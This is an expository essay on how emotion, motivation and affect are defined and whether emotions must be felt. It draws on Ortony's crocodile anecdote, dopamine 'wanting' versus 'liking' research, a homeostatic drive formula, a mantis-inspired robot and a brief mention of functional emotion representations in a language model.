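# Emotion, motivation and affect, and whether an emotion must be felt

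## The question and the words it turns on

Emotion, motivation and affect are basic terms in psychology, and philosophers have argued about emotions, under the name of passions, since Plato and Aristotle. Roughly, motivation is what moves an agent towards or away from something, affect is any state with a positive or negative value, and emotions are states such as fear, anger, pride and disgust. Theorists agree fairly well on what happens in a typical emotion but disagree on what an emotion is, and in particular on whether someone can have one without feeling it. Sigmund Freud, despite his interest in the unconscious, thought that emotions must be felt. The neuroscientist Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, reviews evidence from people and animals and concludes that emotions can occur with or without feeling, a view that many psychologists and neuroscientists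 share.

### A crocodile in a river bed

Ortony, Norman and Revelle (2003), in *Affect and Proto-affect in Effective Functioning*, tell a story that shows why it is hard to settle whether an emotion must be felt. One of them was driving slowly across a dried-up river bed in tropical Africa, with the car windows open, when he disturbed a huge crocodile. He braked, rolled up the window on the crocodile's side and then his own, and drove on, shaking, with his heart pounding. He became aware of how terrified he was only when he thought he was safe.

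The paper concedes that stopping was a poor choice, since a crocodile was unlikely to climb through the window of a moving car. The driver had not thought it through. He followed two familiar routines, first stopping the car and then closing the windows.

Motivation was present from the moment he braked, since something was moving him to put a barrier between himself and the crocodile. Affect was probably present too, since he had registered the animal as bad. It is harder to say when emotion and feeling began. To say that he later realised how frightened he was suggests that he was already afraid before he noticed it. Yet Ortony and colleagues deny that he acted out of fear. On their reading, he first had a feeling of "primitive fear", which included some awareness of his bodily changes, and the full emotion came only when he had interpreted his racing heart, his clumsy reactions and the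 situation he had escaped. Their model separates reactive, routine and reflective levels of processing, and places full emotions only at the reflective level. But the story also fits the view that he was afraid from the first second and too busy to notice.

### The parts of an emotional episode

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) gives the example of a hiker who meets a grizzly bear on the path. The hiker evaluates the bear as dangerous. Heart rate and blood pressure go up, the upper eyelids rise, the jaw drops and the lips stretch sideways. The hiker's attention narrows to what matters, and the hiker feels an unpleasant sensation and is inclined to flee. Other emotions have different profiles. Tappolet's *Foundations of Emotion* (2025) describes a woman who opens her fridge and finds spoiled food. She feels nauseous, her heart slows down, her nose wrinkles, and she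 wants to get rid of the food without touching it.

Psychologists commonly divide emotion into five components: appraisal, readiness to act, bodily change, expression and feeling. Bonard (2024), in *Emotions Represent Evaluative Properties Unconsciously*, takes this list from a review by Scherer and Moors. Appraisal is the evaluation of a situation in light of one's own needs, goals and values. Researchers introduced the concept to explain why the same mouse in the kitchen frightens one person and angers another.

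The agreement covers only typical episodes. The main schools of emotion theory disagree about which components an emotion must have, a question known as the "problem of parts". Theorists in the feeling tradition identify emotions with a kind of conscious experience, as William James did in 1884 when he called an emotion the feeling of bodily changes. Others treat the evaluation or the motivation to act as central.

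For nearly every component of emotion, there is a case in which it seems to be missing. Bonard notes that electrical or chemical stimulation can apparently produce an emotion without an appraisal. Regret and relief concern a past that no action can change, so it is unclear what they make anyone ready to do. In *The Challenge of “Defining” Emotions*, the psychologist Ortony (2025) gives the example of quiet satisfaction at having solved a difficult puzzle, which may involve no notable bodily change or facial expression. These cases are all open to dispute, but they show that proving feeling inessential would require an episode that is clearly an emotion and that its subject clearly does not feel. It is very hard to establish that the subject feels nothing.

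### Working definitions

*Motivation* is whatever moves an agent towards or away from some state of affairs. Examples are thirst, the wish for a promotion and the driver's urge to get the window shut. Motivation does not require emotion, since a commuter can want to take the subway to work without being glad or anxious about it. Emotion is harder to separate from motivation. Berridge doubts that any absolute distinction is possible, because fear could be an emotion that a stimulus sets off, a motivation to reach a goal, or both.

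*Affect* is the broadest of the terms. It covers emotions, moods and preferences, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Emotion* also includes sensations such as pain. All of these have valence, a positive or negative character. Authors differ on whether affect must be conscious, and even a single author's usage can be unclear. In their 2003 chapter, Ortony and colleagues describe affect as what the organism feels, but its simplest form in their model is just the assignment of positive or negative value to a stimulus. Writing alone in 2025, Ortony describes an "undifferentiated affect", a general good or bad state that is often inaccessible to consciousness.

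A *mood* is an affective state with no particular object. If someone is dejected that the government failed to pass a law, that is an emotion about the law. The same failure may also help bring on a depressed mood, but that mood is not about the law. Ortony prefers this test to the popular one, which is how long the state lasts, because some moods pass in a few minutes and some emotions last for hours. Usage also varies here, and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, according to *Conscious experience and emotion* (2026), counts objectless states such as tension and wellbeing as "background emotions".

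An *emotion* is a state such as fear, anger or pride that is usually about something and usually involves some mixture of appraisal, bodily change, readiness to act and feeling. This definition leaves feeling optional, because requiring it would decide in advance whether an emotion must be felt. Ortony does require it, defining an emotion as a conscious state that is about something specific, matters to the person, is positive or negative, and cannot be started or stopped at will. He contrasts this with a definition by Walla and colleagues, published in the same special issue as his, on which an emotion is an observable behavioural response that communicates an inner feeling.

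*Feeling* is the conscious experience of being in a state. Many feelings, such as hunger, confusion and the sense that something is familiar, are not emotions. Some authors use the word more narrowly. In the 2003 chapter, feelings are read-outs of what the brain has registered about the body, such as muscle tension and gut activity, together with changes in alertness.

Readers who miss how Damasio uses "emotion" and "feeling" will misread much of the literature. In an interview, Scientific American's *Feeling Our Emotions*, he describes the emotional reaction as something that happens in the body automatically and unconsciously. The feeling of fear arises only when the brain reads its maps of the body's altered state. He therefore calls the bodily response the emotion and the mental image of that response the feeling. Ortony and colleagues instead define an emotion as a feeling plus an interpretation,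 because they hold that emotions have cognitive content (the driver's fear is about a crocodile) and that feelings on their own do not.

In the river bed example, Damasio would put the emotion at the brake pedal and the feeling afterwards, while Ortony and colleagues reverse the order. Much of this difference is in vocabulary. Damasio, whom Berridge quotes, thinks it unfortunate that emotions and the experience of them go by the same name.

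The question is only partly about vocabulary. Ortony compares defining emotion to the International Astronomical Union's 2006 decision to set three conditions for being a planet, which excluded Pluto. The astronomers were making a category precise, and he thinks emotion theorists should do the same. Berridge grants that anyone may reserve the word "emotion" for conscious feelings, but denies that this choice establishes anything about how minds work. He is right, and that leaves two separate questions. The first is whether there are states with the causes and effects of fear but without the feeling, a factual question that experiments can help answer. The second is whether such a state should be called "fear", which depends on how much else it has in common with felt fear and on what the category is for.

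### Conscious states and standing tendencies

"Conscious" is also ambiguous. In *Consciousness and Emotion*, the philosopher Whiting, who thinks that emotions are always felt, separates two things people may mean by conscious awareness of an emotion. Phenomenal consciousness is the experience itself, or what it is like to be in the state. Reflective consciousness is awareness *that* one is in the state, which a person needs in order to name or report it. For example, few people doubt that there is something it is like for a small child to be frightened, but it would be a stretch to credit the child with beliefs about the emotion.

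Adults can be in a similar position. Bonard discusses a case from the philosopher Sarah Arnaud in which a woman is angry at her sister and sees her in an angry light, yet does not notice that she is angry. (A related term is "access consciousness", which philosophers apply to information that is available for reasoning, for the control of action and for report. Access of this kind need not involve any thought about one's own state.)

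The driver's story shows only a delay in reflective consciousness. He may have felt terror at the first glimpse of the crocodile but had no attention to spare for it. He may have felt only a pounding heart and some vague alarm. He may even have had no experience of fear at all for those few seconds. He cannot tell from memory which of these happened, and the same problem affects anyone who says "I only realised later that I was angry". Ortony thinks such a person was not angry until they realised it. But if we distinguish the two kinds of consciousness, the person may have been angry, and felt the anger, before realising it.

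A different confusion comes from using one word for both episodes and tendencies. Tappolet gives the example of a woman who fears dogs. She need not be experiencing fear now, but she is disposed to experience it when a dog is nearby. The fear she has when a dog appears is an occurrent state, meaning one that is going on at a particular time.

A man in dreamless sleep still fears heights and still loves his wife. Whiting explains this in two ways, either of which is consistent with the view that emotions must be felt. One is that a standing fear of heights is a disposition to have emotions, not itself an emotion. The other is that the emotion is the episode, and only the *having* of it persists through the night, much as a sleeping bird has an alarm call while making no sound. The serious dispute is about occurrent states: whether something going on in the driver as he reached for the window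 was fear, if he did not feel it.

### Three answers, and what depends on them

According to the feeling theory, an emotion is a conscious feeling or cannot exist without one, so the driver was not afraid until he felt afraid. According to the potential-for-feeling view, an emotion can go unfelt as long as its subject is capable of feeling it. On a functional account, a state is an emotion because of what causes it and what it does, whether or not anyone could feel it.

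The potential-for-feeling view concerns a state that is active now, and it requires that this very state could be felt. It is easily confused with the point about dispositions, but a disposition, such as a sleeper's fear of heights, is a tendency to enter such states later.

In animal research, the choice between these answers determines what an experiment can show. According to the review *Emotion in Nonverbal Communication* (2025), scientists who study animal emotion measure brain activity, bodily signs such as heart rate and stress hormones, cognitive effects and behaviour, but not conscious experience, which they cannot access. Those measurements may be enough to identify fear in a rat on a functional account, but the feeling theory also requires an argument that the rat feels something. Berridge reports that the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux, who became known for tracing fear circuits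 in rats, now thinks it was a mistake to speak of a "fear system" at all. LeDoux argues that the experiments instead show how rats detect threats and defend themselves.

The same issue affects the treatment of anxiety. LeDoux points out that studies of conditioned fear in animals have not produced effective new drugs for anxiety and panic. If a rat's freezing is only a defensive reaction, a drug that stops the freezing might leave a patient feeling as frightened as before. Berridge answers that freezing at a sound that predicts a shock may have been the wrong reaction to test, and that many current anti-anxiety drugs did come from research with animals.

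The disagreement is sharper over machines, because nobody can appeal to a shared biology. At the AI company Anthropic, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found internal representations of emotion concepts in the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 and showed that these influence its behaviour. They call this "functional emotions" and add that it does not imply any subjective experience. For a feeling theorist, the finding therefore does not settle whether the model has real emotions. The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, do not regard a lack of conscious feeling as disqualifying. They decline to call the representations emotions for a different reason. In their judgement, the representations change the model's output but do not reorganise its attention, decision speed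 and motivation the way an emotion does in a person.

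## Motivation: needs, drives, wants and goals

Goldenberg and Gross expect an emotion to reorganise an agent's motivation, so the agent must already have some motivation. Psychologists, neuroscientists and robot builders have described motivation in some detail, and most of their descriptions leave out feeling.

### Reflexes and motivated behaviour

A cold animal shivers, and it may also learn to press a lever that turns on a heater. Shivering is a reflex, a fixed response to cold. Pressing the lever is motivated behaviour, because the animal does it when it is cold, stops when it is warm, and will try something else if the lever jams. Trying something else matters most to the distinction, because many reflexes also depend on the state of the body (a warm animal does not shiver), but a reflex does not involve trying other ways to get the same result.

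*The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) uses the same test to argue against the idea that addiction is only a habit. Someone addicted to a drug has to raise money, find a seller and negotiate a purchase, often in difficult circumstances that change from day to day, and an automatic chain of responses could not do that.

### From needs to goals

Aaron Sloman, Ron Chrisley and Matthias Scheutz (2005), in *The Architectural Basis of Affective States and Processes*, build up the notion of a goal from simpler parts. They start with needs, which are conditions for something else, such as survival. An animal needs water to stay alive, for example. Something can have a need without having a mind or any internal sign of the need. A tree needs water, and a sailor with scurvy needs vitamin C even if he has never heard of it.

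The next step is a state whose function is to serve the need. Suppose a sensor in an animal detects that its body is low on water, and this puts the animal into a state that makes it search for water and drink. The state's function is to get water, even when it fails, as when thirst leads the animal to a dry waterhole. A simple creature could manage with only this, searching while the sensor was active and stopping when the signal stopped.

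A goal requires a representation of the need that outlasts the signal from the sensor. For example, a hiker notices that she is thirsty, but then a steep descent takes up all her attention. She no longer notices her thirst, but she still means to fill her bottle at the next stream.

Because the representation is still there, she can postpone drinking until the path is safe. She can compare this goal with another, such as reaching the hut before dark, and decide which comes first. She can also check the result against her goal and learn from it, for example by remembering that this stream is dry in August. A bare sensor signal would allow none of this, because once it stopped there would be nothing left to postpone, compare or check.

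An agent that can form goals can form some that serve no need. Some start as means to an end and persist after that end is met, as when a man who saved money to feed his family keeps hoarding it after they are provided for. Others come from mechanisms that served a need in general but do not serve it in this case. A collector's desire for a rare stamp can get him out of bed as effectively as thirst can. Motivation therefore cannot be defined as whatever serves a need, although needs may explain why motivated creatures exist.

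None of these definitions refers to experience, so we can say what a goal is without settling whether anything feels it. The hiker plainly does feel thirst, and the definitions are consistent with that.

### Drive as a distance

Needs and goals differ in strength, and *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) offers a way to calculate that strength. Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The paper derives the reward from the state of the body, whereas the usual theory takes it as given.

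They describe the body at time $t$ as a point $H_t$ in a space with one dimension for each quantity that the body regulates, such as glucose or temperature. The ideal state, or set point, is another point, $H^*$. Drive is the distance between the two:

$$D(H_t) = \sqrt[m]{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left|h_i^* - h_{i,t}\right|^n}$$

Here $h_{i,t}$ is the current level of quantity $i$, $h_i^*$ is its ideal level, and $n$ and $m$ are adjustable numbers that control how steeply drive rises as the body moves away from its set point. If a meal or a drink changes the body by $K_t$, its reward is the resulting fall in drive:

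$$r(H_t, K_t) = D(H_t) - D(H_t + K_t)$$

With one quantity, $n = 4$ and $m = 2$, drive is the square of the deficit. Food that cuts a deficit from 10 to 8 is worth 100 − 64 = 36, while the same amount of food cuts a deficit of 4 to 2 and is worth only 16 − 4 = 12. This matches the familiar fact that food is more rewarding to a hungrier animal.

The same formula implies that a strong need makes satisfying a weaker one less valuable. If thirst is added as a second quantity, with a deficit of 10, the food that was worth 12 is now worth about 1.2, because nearly all of the distance comes from lack of water. Keramati and Gutkin cite evidence that strong needs suppress unrelated ones in this way, as hunger suppresses sexual behaviour. The formula also favours a certain amount of food over a gamble with the same average. At a deficit of 10, two units of food for certain are worth 36, while an even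 chance of four units or nothing is worth 32 on average.

Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent that maximises its rewards in this sense also keeps its body as close as possible to the set point, provided it discounts later rewards, counting them for less than earlier ones. Without discounting, the total reward depends only on where the body starts and ends, so an animal that starved for a week and then ate its fill would earn the same total reward as one that had eaten every day.

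Keramati and Gutkin's theory revives the psychologist Clark Hull's proposal that reward is the reduction of a drive, the dominant theory of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s. Hull's theory had trouble explaining behaviour that comes before any deficit. In one experiment, animals received a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, always after the same signal. The drop in temperature gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the signal without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. They had learned to warm themselves in advance. Keramati and Gutkin showed in a simulation that an agent that adds up its future deviations from the set point will learn to do this.

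A harder problem for Hull's theory was that filling a deficit is not always rewarding. Thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that delivered the same amount straight to the stomach. Keramati and Gutkin reply that the brain uses taste and smell to estimate how much a food or drink will reduce the drive, and learns from that estimate. This would also explain why animals work for saccharin, which has no calories.

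Their treatment of overeating is less convincing. To explain why people go on eating very tasty food when they are full, they add a separate term for tastiness that does not depend on drive. This fits the behaviour, but by adding it they concede that some reward has nothing to do with bodily need. Others have since extended the theory, for example to dopamine responses in animals short of salt, in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, and to eating over long periods, in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*.

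The equations have terms for bodily quantities, distances and differences, but none for feeling. Drive theorists of Hull's time usually thought of a drive as an unpleasant state that pushes the animal to act. Adding the assumption that a large $D$ feels bad would not change any of the model's predictions.

### "Wanting" and "liking"

Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, argued that pursuit and pleasure depend on different processes in the brain, although it is natural to think that animals pursue food and drink for the pleasure they give. They use "wanting", in quotation marks, for the pull that a reward, or a cue that predicts it, has on an animal, which they also call incentive salience. "Liking" is the immediate positive reaction to the reward itself. The quotation marks signal that either process may or may not be conscious.

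They measured "liking" by facial reactions. Human babies lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one, and so do rats. In the 1980s most neuroscientists, including Berridge and Robinson, believed that the brain chemical dopamine produced pleasure. If so, a rat without dopamine should stop reacting to sugar. An experiment reported in *Taste reactivity analysis of 6-hydroxydopamine-induced aphagia* (1989) tested this prediction using a toxin that destroys dopamine neurons.

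Some of the rats in these experiments lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the relevant parts of the brain and never ate or drank of their own accord. They still responded to the value of food placed in their mouths. When the experimenters gave them a sweet solution this way, they licked their lips as normal rats do. They could also learn to dislike a taste they had liked, and they gaped at it after training had made it aversive.

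Experiments that stimulate the dopamine system make it unlikely that they had only lost the ability to start moving. When Berridge and colleagues did this to rats with an electrode, the rats ate much more, but their facial reactions to the food were no more positive.

The effect also comes and goes with the cue for a reward, which general restlessness would not do. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009) describes an experiment in which amphetamine in a rat's nucleus accumbens, a main target of dopamine neurons, made the rat work harder for sugar only while a cue for sugar was present, and its ordinary rate of lever pressing stayed the same. *Nucleus accumbens corticotropin-releasing factor increases cue-triggered motivation for sucrose reward* reports a similar effect from a stress-related brain chemical, with each burst of pressing lasting about a minute.

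Another experiment shows how "wanting" differs from a goal based on past experience. Rats learned that the appearance of a metal lever meant a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea, and they shrank from the lever. The experimenters then gave them drugs that made their bodies lose sodium, which had never happened to them before. The next time the lever appeared, the rats jumped on it and nibbled it, even though they had not yet tasted the salt in their new state and so had no memory of its being good. By contrast, Berridge reports that people with a new salt deficiency may feel slightly ill without craving salt until they come across some.

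An animal can "want" something that hurts it. Robinson and Berridge describe rats whose amygdala, a region that can recruit the dopamine system, was stimulated whenever they encountered a rod that gave mild electric shocks. Ordinary rats avoid such a rod after one or two shocks, but these rats hovered over it, touched it repeatedly and climbed a barrier to reach it. Nothing suggested that they had come to like the shocks.

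### Addiction and the state of the evidence

Robinson and Berridge apply the distinction to addiction. In vulnerable people, they argue, repeated drug use leaves the dopamine system over-reactive to drugs and associated cues, such as a place or a pipe. This sensitisation lasts for months or years, long after withdrawal has passed, and it increases "wanting" without increasing "liking". A man may sincerely intend to stay off cocaine, expect little pleasure from it, and still feel a powerful urge to use it when he meets his old dealer. On this theory, his considered goal conflicts with the urge triggered by the cue, and neither motivation need be an attempt to escape distress.

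In a ten-year study of heavy drinkers, those who developed alcohol use disorder reported wanting alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high and roughly constant. Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine neurons, yet patients who are apathetic about rewards still rate milkshakes as highly as other people do. Up to 45 per cent of patients who take drugs that directly stimulate dopamine receptors may develop strong new urges, which sometimes lead to compulsive gambling, shopping or sex.

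Robinson and Berridge think there is now a consensus that dopamine's main role in reward is in "wanting". The separate roles of dopamine and opioids in "wanting" and liking are less settled. In the clinical trial reported in *Opioid antagonism modulates wanting-related frontostriatal connectivity*, a drug that blocks opioid receptors reduced how much people wanted rewards, while one that blocks dopamine receptors had no robust effect. This counts against any simple rule that dopamine produces wanting and opioids produce liking. But a null result with one dopamine drug is only weak evidence against the theory, and Berridge's group had already found that opioids increase "wanting" at many sites in the rat brain. Researchers also disagree about whether the theory covers heroin and similar drugs. Robinson and Berridge (2026) argue that it does in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction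 incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*

According to the review *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025), wanting normally follows the value of the reward, and many exceptions involve a disorder or artificial interference with dopamine. This is a fair point about everyday life, where people mostly want what they like, but it does not undermine the distinction between wanting and liking, because interference could not separate them if they were a single process.

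### Hunger

Hunger includes every element in the account of needs and goals. The body needs energy, sensors register a shortage, a state serves the need and, at least in people, there are lasting plans for meals. Hunger also has a characteristic feeling, and drive theorists thought its unpleasantness makes us eat.

Berridge collects evidence against drive theories. Rats do not eat more in a place where they have often been hungry, but a cue for food can start them eating even when they are full. Hungry rats run to a place where they can drink milk, but only walk to one where milk goes directly into their stomachs. Dogs that received their full daily calories through a vein kept eating normal meals and became obese. Berridge concludes that hunger works mainly by making food more attractive.

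Experiments on the brain cells that promote hunger support the same conclusion, though less clearly. Mice that eat when experimenters switch on these cells may later avoid the flavour they tasted at the time, which suggests that the state was unpleasant. In other experiments, mice worked to switch the same cells on. Hunger can be unpleasant, but its unpleasantness seems separable from the motivation to eat.

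Most people would not call hunger an emotion, even though it is felt and can reorganise attention and motivation as thoroughly as fear does. Starving people, for example, dream about food and can hardly look away from it. The best reason for excluding hunger is probably that it registers a shortage in the body, whereas fear involves evaluating a situation, such as a bear on the path.

### A vacuum cleaner and a robot mantis

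Many robot vacuum cleaners return to their dock when the battery runs low, recharge, and then go back to the unfinished part of the floor. Electric charge is a need because the machine cannot clean without it, and the low-battery state has the function of serving that need. If the machine also stores the fact that half the kitchen is still dirty, and acts on this an hour later, it has a simple version of an enduring goal. The needs are really the owner's, since the machine has no stake in a clean kitchen, but this concerns where the goal came from, and the stored goal still steers the machine. On the working definition, the vacuum cleaner has a very minimal kind of motivation, though hardly anyone would say that it has emotions.

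It is more tempting to credit a robot with a drive or an emotion when its programmer has named a variable after one. Arkin's *Moving Up the Food Chain* describes a six-legged robot modelled on the praying mantis. It treats green objects as predators, purple ones as mates, tall orange ones as hiding places and other orange ones as prey. Three variables, called hunger, fear and sex-drive, influence which behaviour the robot carries out. All three start at zero. Hunger and sex-drive rise steadily, hunger twice as fast. Hunger returns to zero when the robot reaches prey, and sex-drive when it reaches a mate. Fear stays at zero until a predator comes into view, then jumps to a fixed high value and returns to zero as soon as the predator is out of sight.

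In one run, the robot stood still while a green object was in view. When the green object was gone, the robot walked to the prey, an orange object. It then ignored the same object and headed for the mate, because its internal state had changed.

Like most scientists who study animal behaviour, Arkin prefers the word "motivation" to "emotion". When pressed, he defines emotions as motivations that support survival by adjusting behaviour already under way, rather than by forming goals through deliberation. This definition is too broad to explain the choice of names. The robot's hunger also supports its survival and only adjusts how strongly it approaches prey, so by Arkin's definition it would be an emotion.

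If we called the robot's fear variable just a motivation, we could still predict every movement the robot makes. We could even rename the variable "predator in view" without losing information, since its value depends only on the current camera image. In this respect the robot's fear is a simpler state than its hunger, which builds up over time and persists whether or not food is in sight. When a predator steps behind a rock, the mantis-robot's fear disappears at once, and the robot will walk past the rock if there is prey on the other side.

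The word "fear" conveys the variable's purpose, avoiding predators, and links the robot to the animal that inspired it. It also leads us to expect behavior that the robot lacks. A frightened animal may stay wary after the threat has disappeared, notice small noises, and treat a predator behind glass differently from one that is free to attack. The robot's variable can interrupt feeding, and some theorists define emotion by this kind of alarm, but most would require at least an evaluation of the danger. A programmer could add the wariness, vigilance and evaluation, and describing the result as "motivation" would then leave out too much, whether or not the robot felt anything.

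## Affect: states that carry positive or negative value

Thirst moves an animal to drink, and it also gives water a positive value and going without it a negative one. Writers on "affect" usually have this value in mind, but they define the term in at least three ways.

### Three definitions

Sloman, Chrisley and Scheutz define affect by its function, as they do needs and goals. A belief-like state serves to record how things are, so it should change if it doesn't match the world. When a desire-like state doesn't match the world, the world should change, because the state's function is to bring that change about. In a central heating system, the thermometer reading is belief-like and the temperature setting is desire-like. Sloman and colleagues count any desire-like state as affective, so the thirsty hiker's plan to fill her bottle at the next stream is an affective state by their definition,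 even while she is thinking only about her footing.

*Core Affect and the Psychological Construction of Emotion* (Russell, 2003) treats affect as something experienced. Russell argues that a person's *core affect* at any moment is a single point on two dimensions, valence (from agony to ecstasy) and arousal (from sleep to frantic excitement). Elation is pleasant and high in arousal, serenity is pleasant and low in arousal, and depression is unpleasant and low in arousal. Core affect is not about anything. Russell compares it to felt body temperature, which people can notice whenever they like and which does not depend on having a word for it or knowing its cause.

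Core affect alone is not enough for most emotions. Fear, anger and jealousy can all involve the same unpleasant, aroused state, so valence and arousal are not enough to distinguish them. An episode of fear typically has other parts, such as attributing the bad feeling to a bear, working out what the bear might do, and running away. Russell denies that a single mechanism called fear produces all of these. People call the episode fear when enough of the parts occur together to resemble their concept of fear, much as they see a constellation in stars that have no special connection.

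Russell requires core affect to be "consciously accessible", but not always conscious. Core affect that is intense or changing fast fills consciousness, while milder core affect stays in the background. He suggests that when it is neutral and stable, it may disappear from consciousness altogether. He also holds that a person always has core affect, which implies that it can exist for a while without being felt. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that the experience and the brain state are two sides of the same coin. His position is close to the potential-for-feeling view, applied to affect instead of emotion. Noticing that one is afraid is a further step, which Russell calls "emotional meta-experience".

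Ortony and colleagues use "affect" for all states with a positive or negative value, including emotions, moods, feelings and preferences. They contrast it with cognition, which concerns meaning, and with motivation and behaviour. They also treat positive and negative affect as at least partly independent, so one thing can cause both. Russell instead places pleasure and displeasure at opposite ends of one scale. He suggests that someone with mixed feelings about a party perceives both good and bad things in it but has only one core affect at a time, a hypothesis he had not yet tested.

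Some ordinary states count as affective under one definition but not another. A man who is drowsy and finds this neither pleasant nor unpleasant has a core affect, but his state has no value, so it falls outside the class that Ortony and colleagues describe. The hiker's plan is affective under Sloman and colleagues' definition, but Ortony and colleagues would class it as motivation. Russell describes a depressed patient who admits that a sunset is beautiful but feels no better for seeing it. He says that the patient perceives the sunset's "affective quality", its capacity to change how someone feels, without any change in core affect. If the perception does not move the patient to do anything, it is not desire-like either.

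Ortony and colleagues start from positive or negative value, which helps in asking whether an emotion must be felt. Counting every desire-like state as affective makes it harder to describe the rats that "wanted" a rod that shocked them but showed no sign of liking it. If affect must be consciously accessible, the definition rules out in advance any positive or negative reaction that its subject could never feel.

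### Affect at three levels

Ortony and colleagues describe affect, motivation, cognition and behaviour at each of three levels of processing. The lowest, the *reactive* level, consists of fast, biologically fixed responses. It recognises simple patterns, such as a looming object, a bitter taste or a smiling face, and triggers approach or avoidance. Because the recognition is crude, it produces false alarms and misses some threats. In animals that have higher levels, the reactive level also interrupts those levels so that they attend to what has happened.

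The reactive level has no cognition, and its only motivations are simple drives. A newt has a drive to mate under water and a drive to come up for air, and when it cannot satisfy both, the more urgent one suppresses the other. The only affect at this level is *proto-affect*, the assignment of positive or negative value to a stimulus.

A baby that tastes something bitter grimaces, turns its head away and spits. According to Ortony and colleagues, the negative value, the urge to expel the substance and the spitting are so closely tied at this reactive level that it makes little sense to separate them. Dislike or disgust, which an onlooker would attribute to the baby, would require an interpretation that only a higher level can supply. Higher levels can also overrule the reactive level, which is how adults come to enjoy alcohol and spicy sauces.

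Motivation at this level disappears along with its cue, like the mantis robot's fear.

The *routine* level carries out well-learned skills, such as driving or understanding a sentence. It relies on implicit expectations learned from experience. When something violates them, the routine level can detect the mismatch and try a familiar remedy, but it cannot work out what the mismatch means. Ortony and colleagues regard the resulting interruption as a primitive form of surprise. They do not count it as an emotion or any other kind of affect, because the system has not yet determined whether the event is good or bad. In support, they cite a finding that one region of the amygdala responds similarly to fear and surprise, while another responds to fear but not to surprise.

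Because the routine level can represent a possible future as well as the present, it can have four kinds of affective state:

| | Good thing | Bad thing |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Positive feeling, roughly happiness | Negative feeling, roughly distress |
| Possible future | Positive feeling, roughly excitement | Negative feeling, roughly fear |

Ortony and colleagues call these states "primitive emotions" and advise against using their ordinary names, which suggest something more elaborate. At this level, affect, motivation and behaviour are separate. A person can have an urge without acting on it, and the urge can outlast its cue and fade only when the person satisfies it. Their example is the Zeigarnik effect, people's tendency to remember interrupted activities better than completed ones.

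The *reflective* level examines what the lower levels are doing and influences them, but it neither receives information directly from the senses nor controls the muscles. It also gives a person a conception of self, explicit plans, and the ability to think about what might have happened instead. At the routine level, a student waiting for an exam result may have a positive feeling about a possible pass or a negative feeling about a possible fail. Once she knows the result, she can be pleased that she passed as she had hoped, disappointed that she did not, relieved that she avoided the failure she feared, or upset that it happened. Ortony and colleagues count these four states as full emotions because they are about something and she has conscious access to what that is.

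The levels also suggest an answer to the old question of whether an emotion or the bodily reaction comes first. William James argued that we are afraid because we tremble, rather than the reverse. Ortony and colleagues think this is right when the lower levels respond first, as when someone meets a bear, but wrong for someone who loses a fortune, goes over what trusted associates did, and becomes angry only after deciding that one of them is to blame.

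In this model, a full emotion is an interpreted feeling, so feelings are "necessary but not sufficient" for emotion. A calm judgement that crocodiles are dangerous, for example, is not fear, because it involves no feeling. The model therefore allows for unfelt affect, in the form of proto-affect, but not unfelt emotion.

The evidence supports the model's levels better than it supports this claim about emotion. Ortony and colleagues point out that damage to the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the brain, leaves routine behaviour and well-learned skills intact. This suggests that reflective control is separate from routine action, but it does not show that a state without reflection falls short of fear. They also say that emotion has no sharp boundary and that the reflective cases are its best examples, so primitive fear may be a less typical emotion.

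They reserve the word "consciousness" for the reflective level but allow that a creature can be aware of its feelings at the routine level without being aware of itself. On this view, a toddler who is terrified of a dog would have primitive fear. A feeling theorist who requires only phenomenal consciousness could say that the toddler is simply afraid.

Their definition of feelings as read-outs of bodily changes and alertness also does not easily fit Ortony's later example of quiet satisfaction at solving a puzzle. The example fits the model only if a slight shift in alertness or attention counts as a feeling.

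### Moods, sentiments, traits and attitudes

Much of what people call affect is a standing tendency, or affective disposition, rather than an event. A *sentiment*, such as love for a brother, is a tendency to have many different emotions about one object: joy when he does well, fear when he is ill, anger when someone cheats him. A *trait*, such as irritability, is a tendency to have one kind of emotion about many objects. An *attitude*, such as disapproval of hunting, is a settled evaluation that may lead to an emotion or only to an action, such as voting. Ortony and colleagues think of personality traits as settings of the whole system, such as how strongly a person approaches good things or how easily its lower levels interrupt its higher ones.

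The philosopher Gilbert Ryle thought the word "emotion" covers at least four things: inclinations, moods, agitations and feelings. Inclinations are motives such as vanity. Agitations, such as panic, are disturbances that occur when an inclination meets an obstacle or conflicts with another. Moods are temporary conditions, like an illness or a spell of weather, that affect everything a person does. Feelings are pangs, throbs and flutters. Ryle held that only feelings are occurrences, and that the rest are propensities. Calling a man vain describes how he tends to behave, such as by steering conversations towards himself, rather than an event inside him.

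Stout, in *Ryle's conceptions of emotional behaviour*, objects that Ryle's division leaves out states such as glowing with pride because one's daughter has won a prize, or feeling angry with a friend for betraying a confidence. The objection is strong because such pride occurs at a particular time, unlike vanity, and is about something, unlike a throb. Most theories treat states like these as the central cases of emotion, so Ryle's division works better for the rest of affect.

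A woman who fears spiders but is asleep in a room without any is a good test of the three definitions of affect. Russell's terms apply only to events, so her fear of spiders does not count as affect while she sleeps. She has some core affect, near the bottom of the arousal scale, but it has nothing to do with spiders. Ortony and colleagues should agree that her fear is not affect at that moment, because there is no spider for her to assign a value to. Sloman and colleagues could count it as affect even while she sleeps, if it is a dormant state whose function is to keep her away from spiders.

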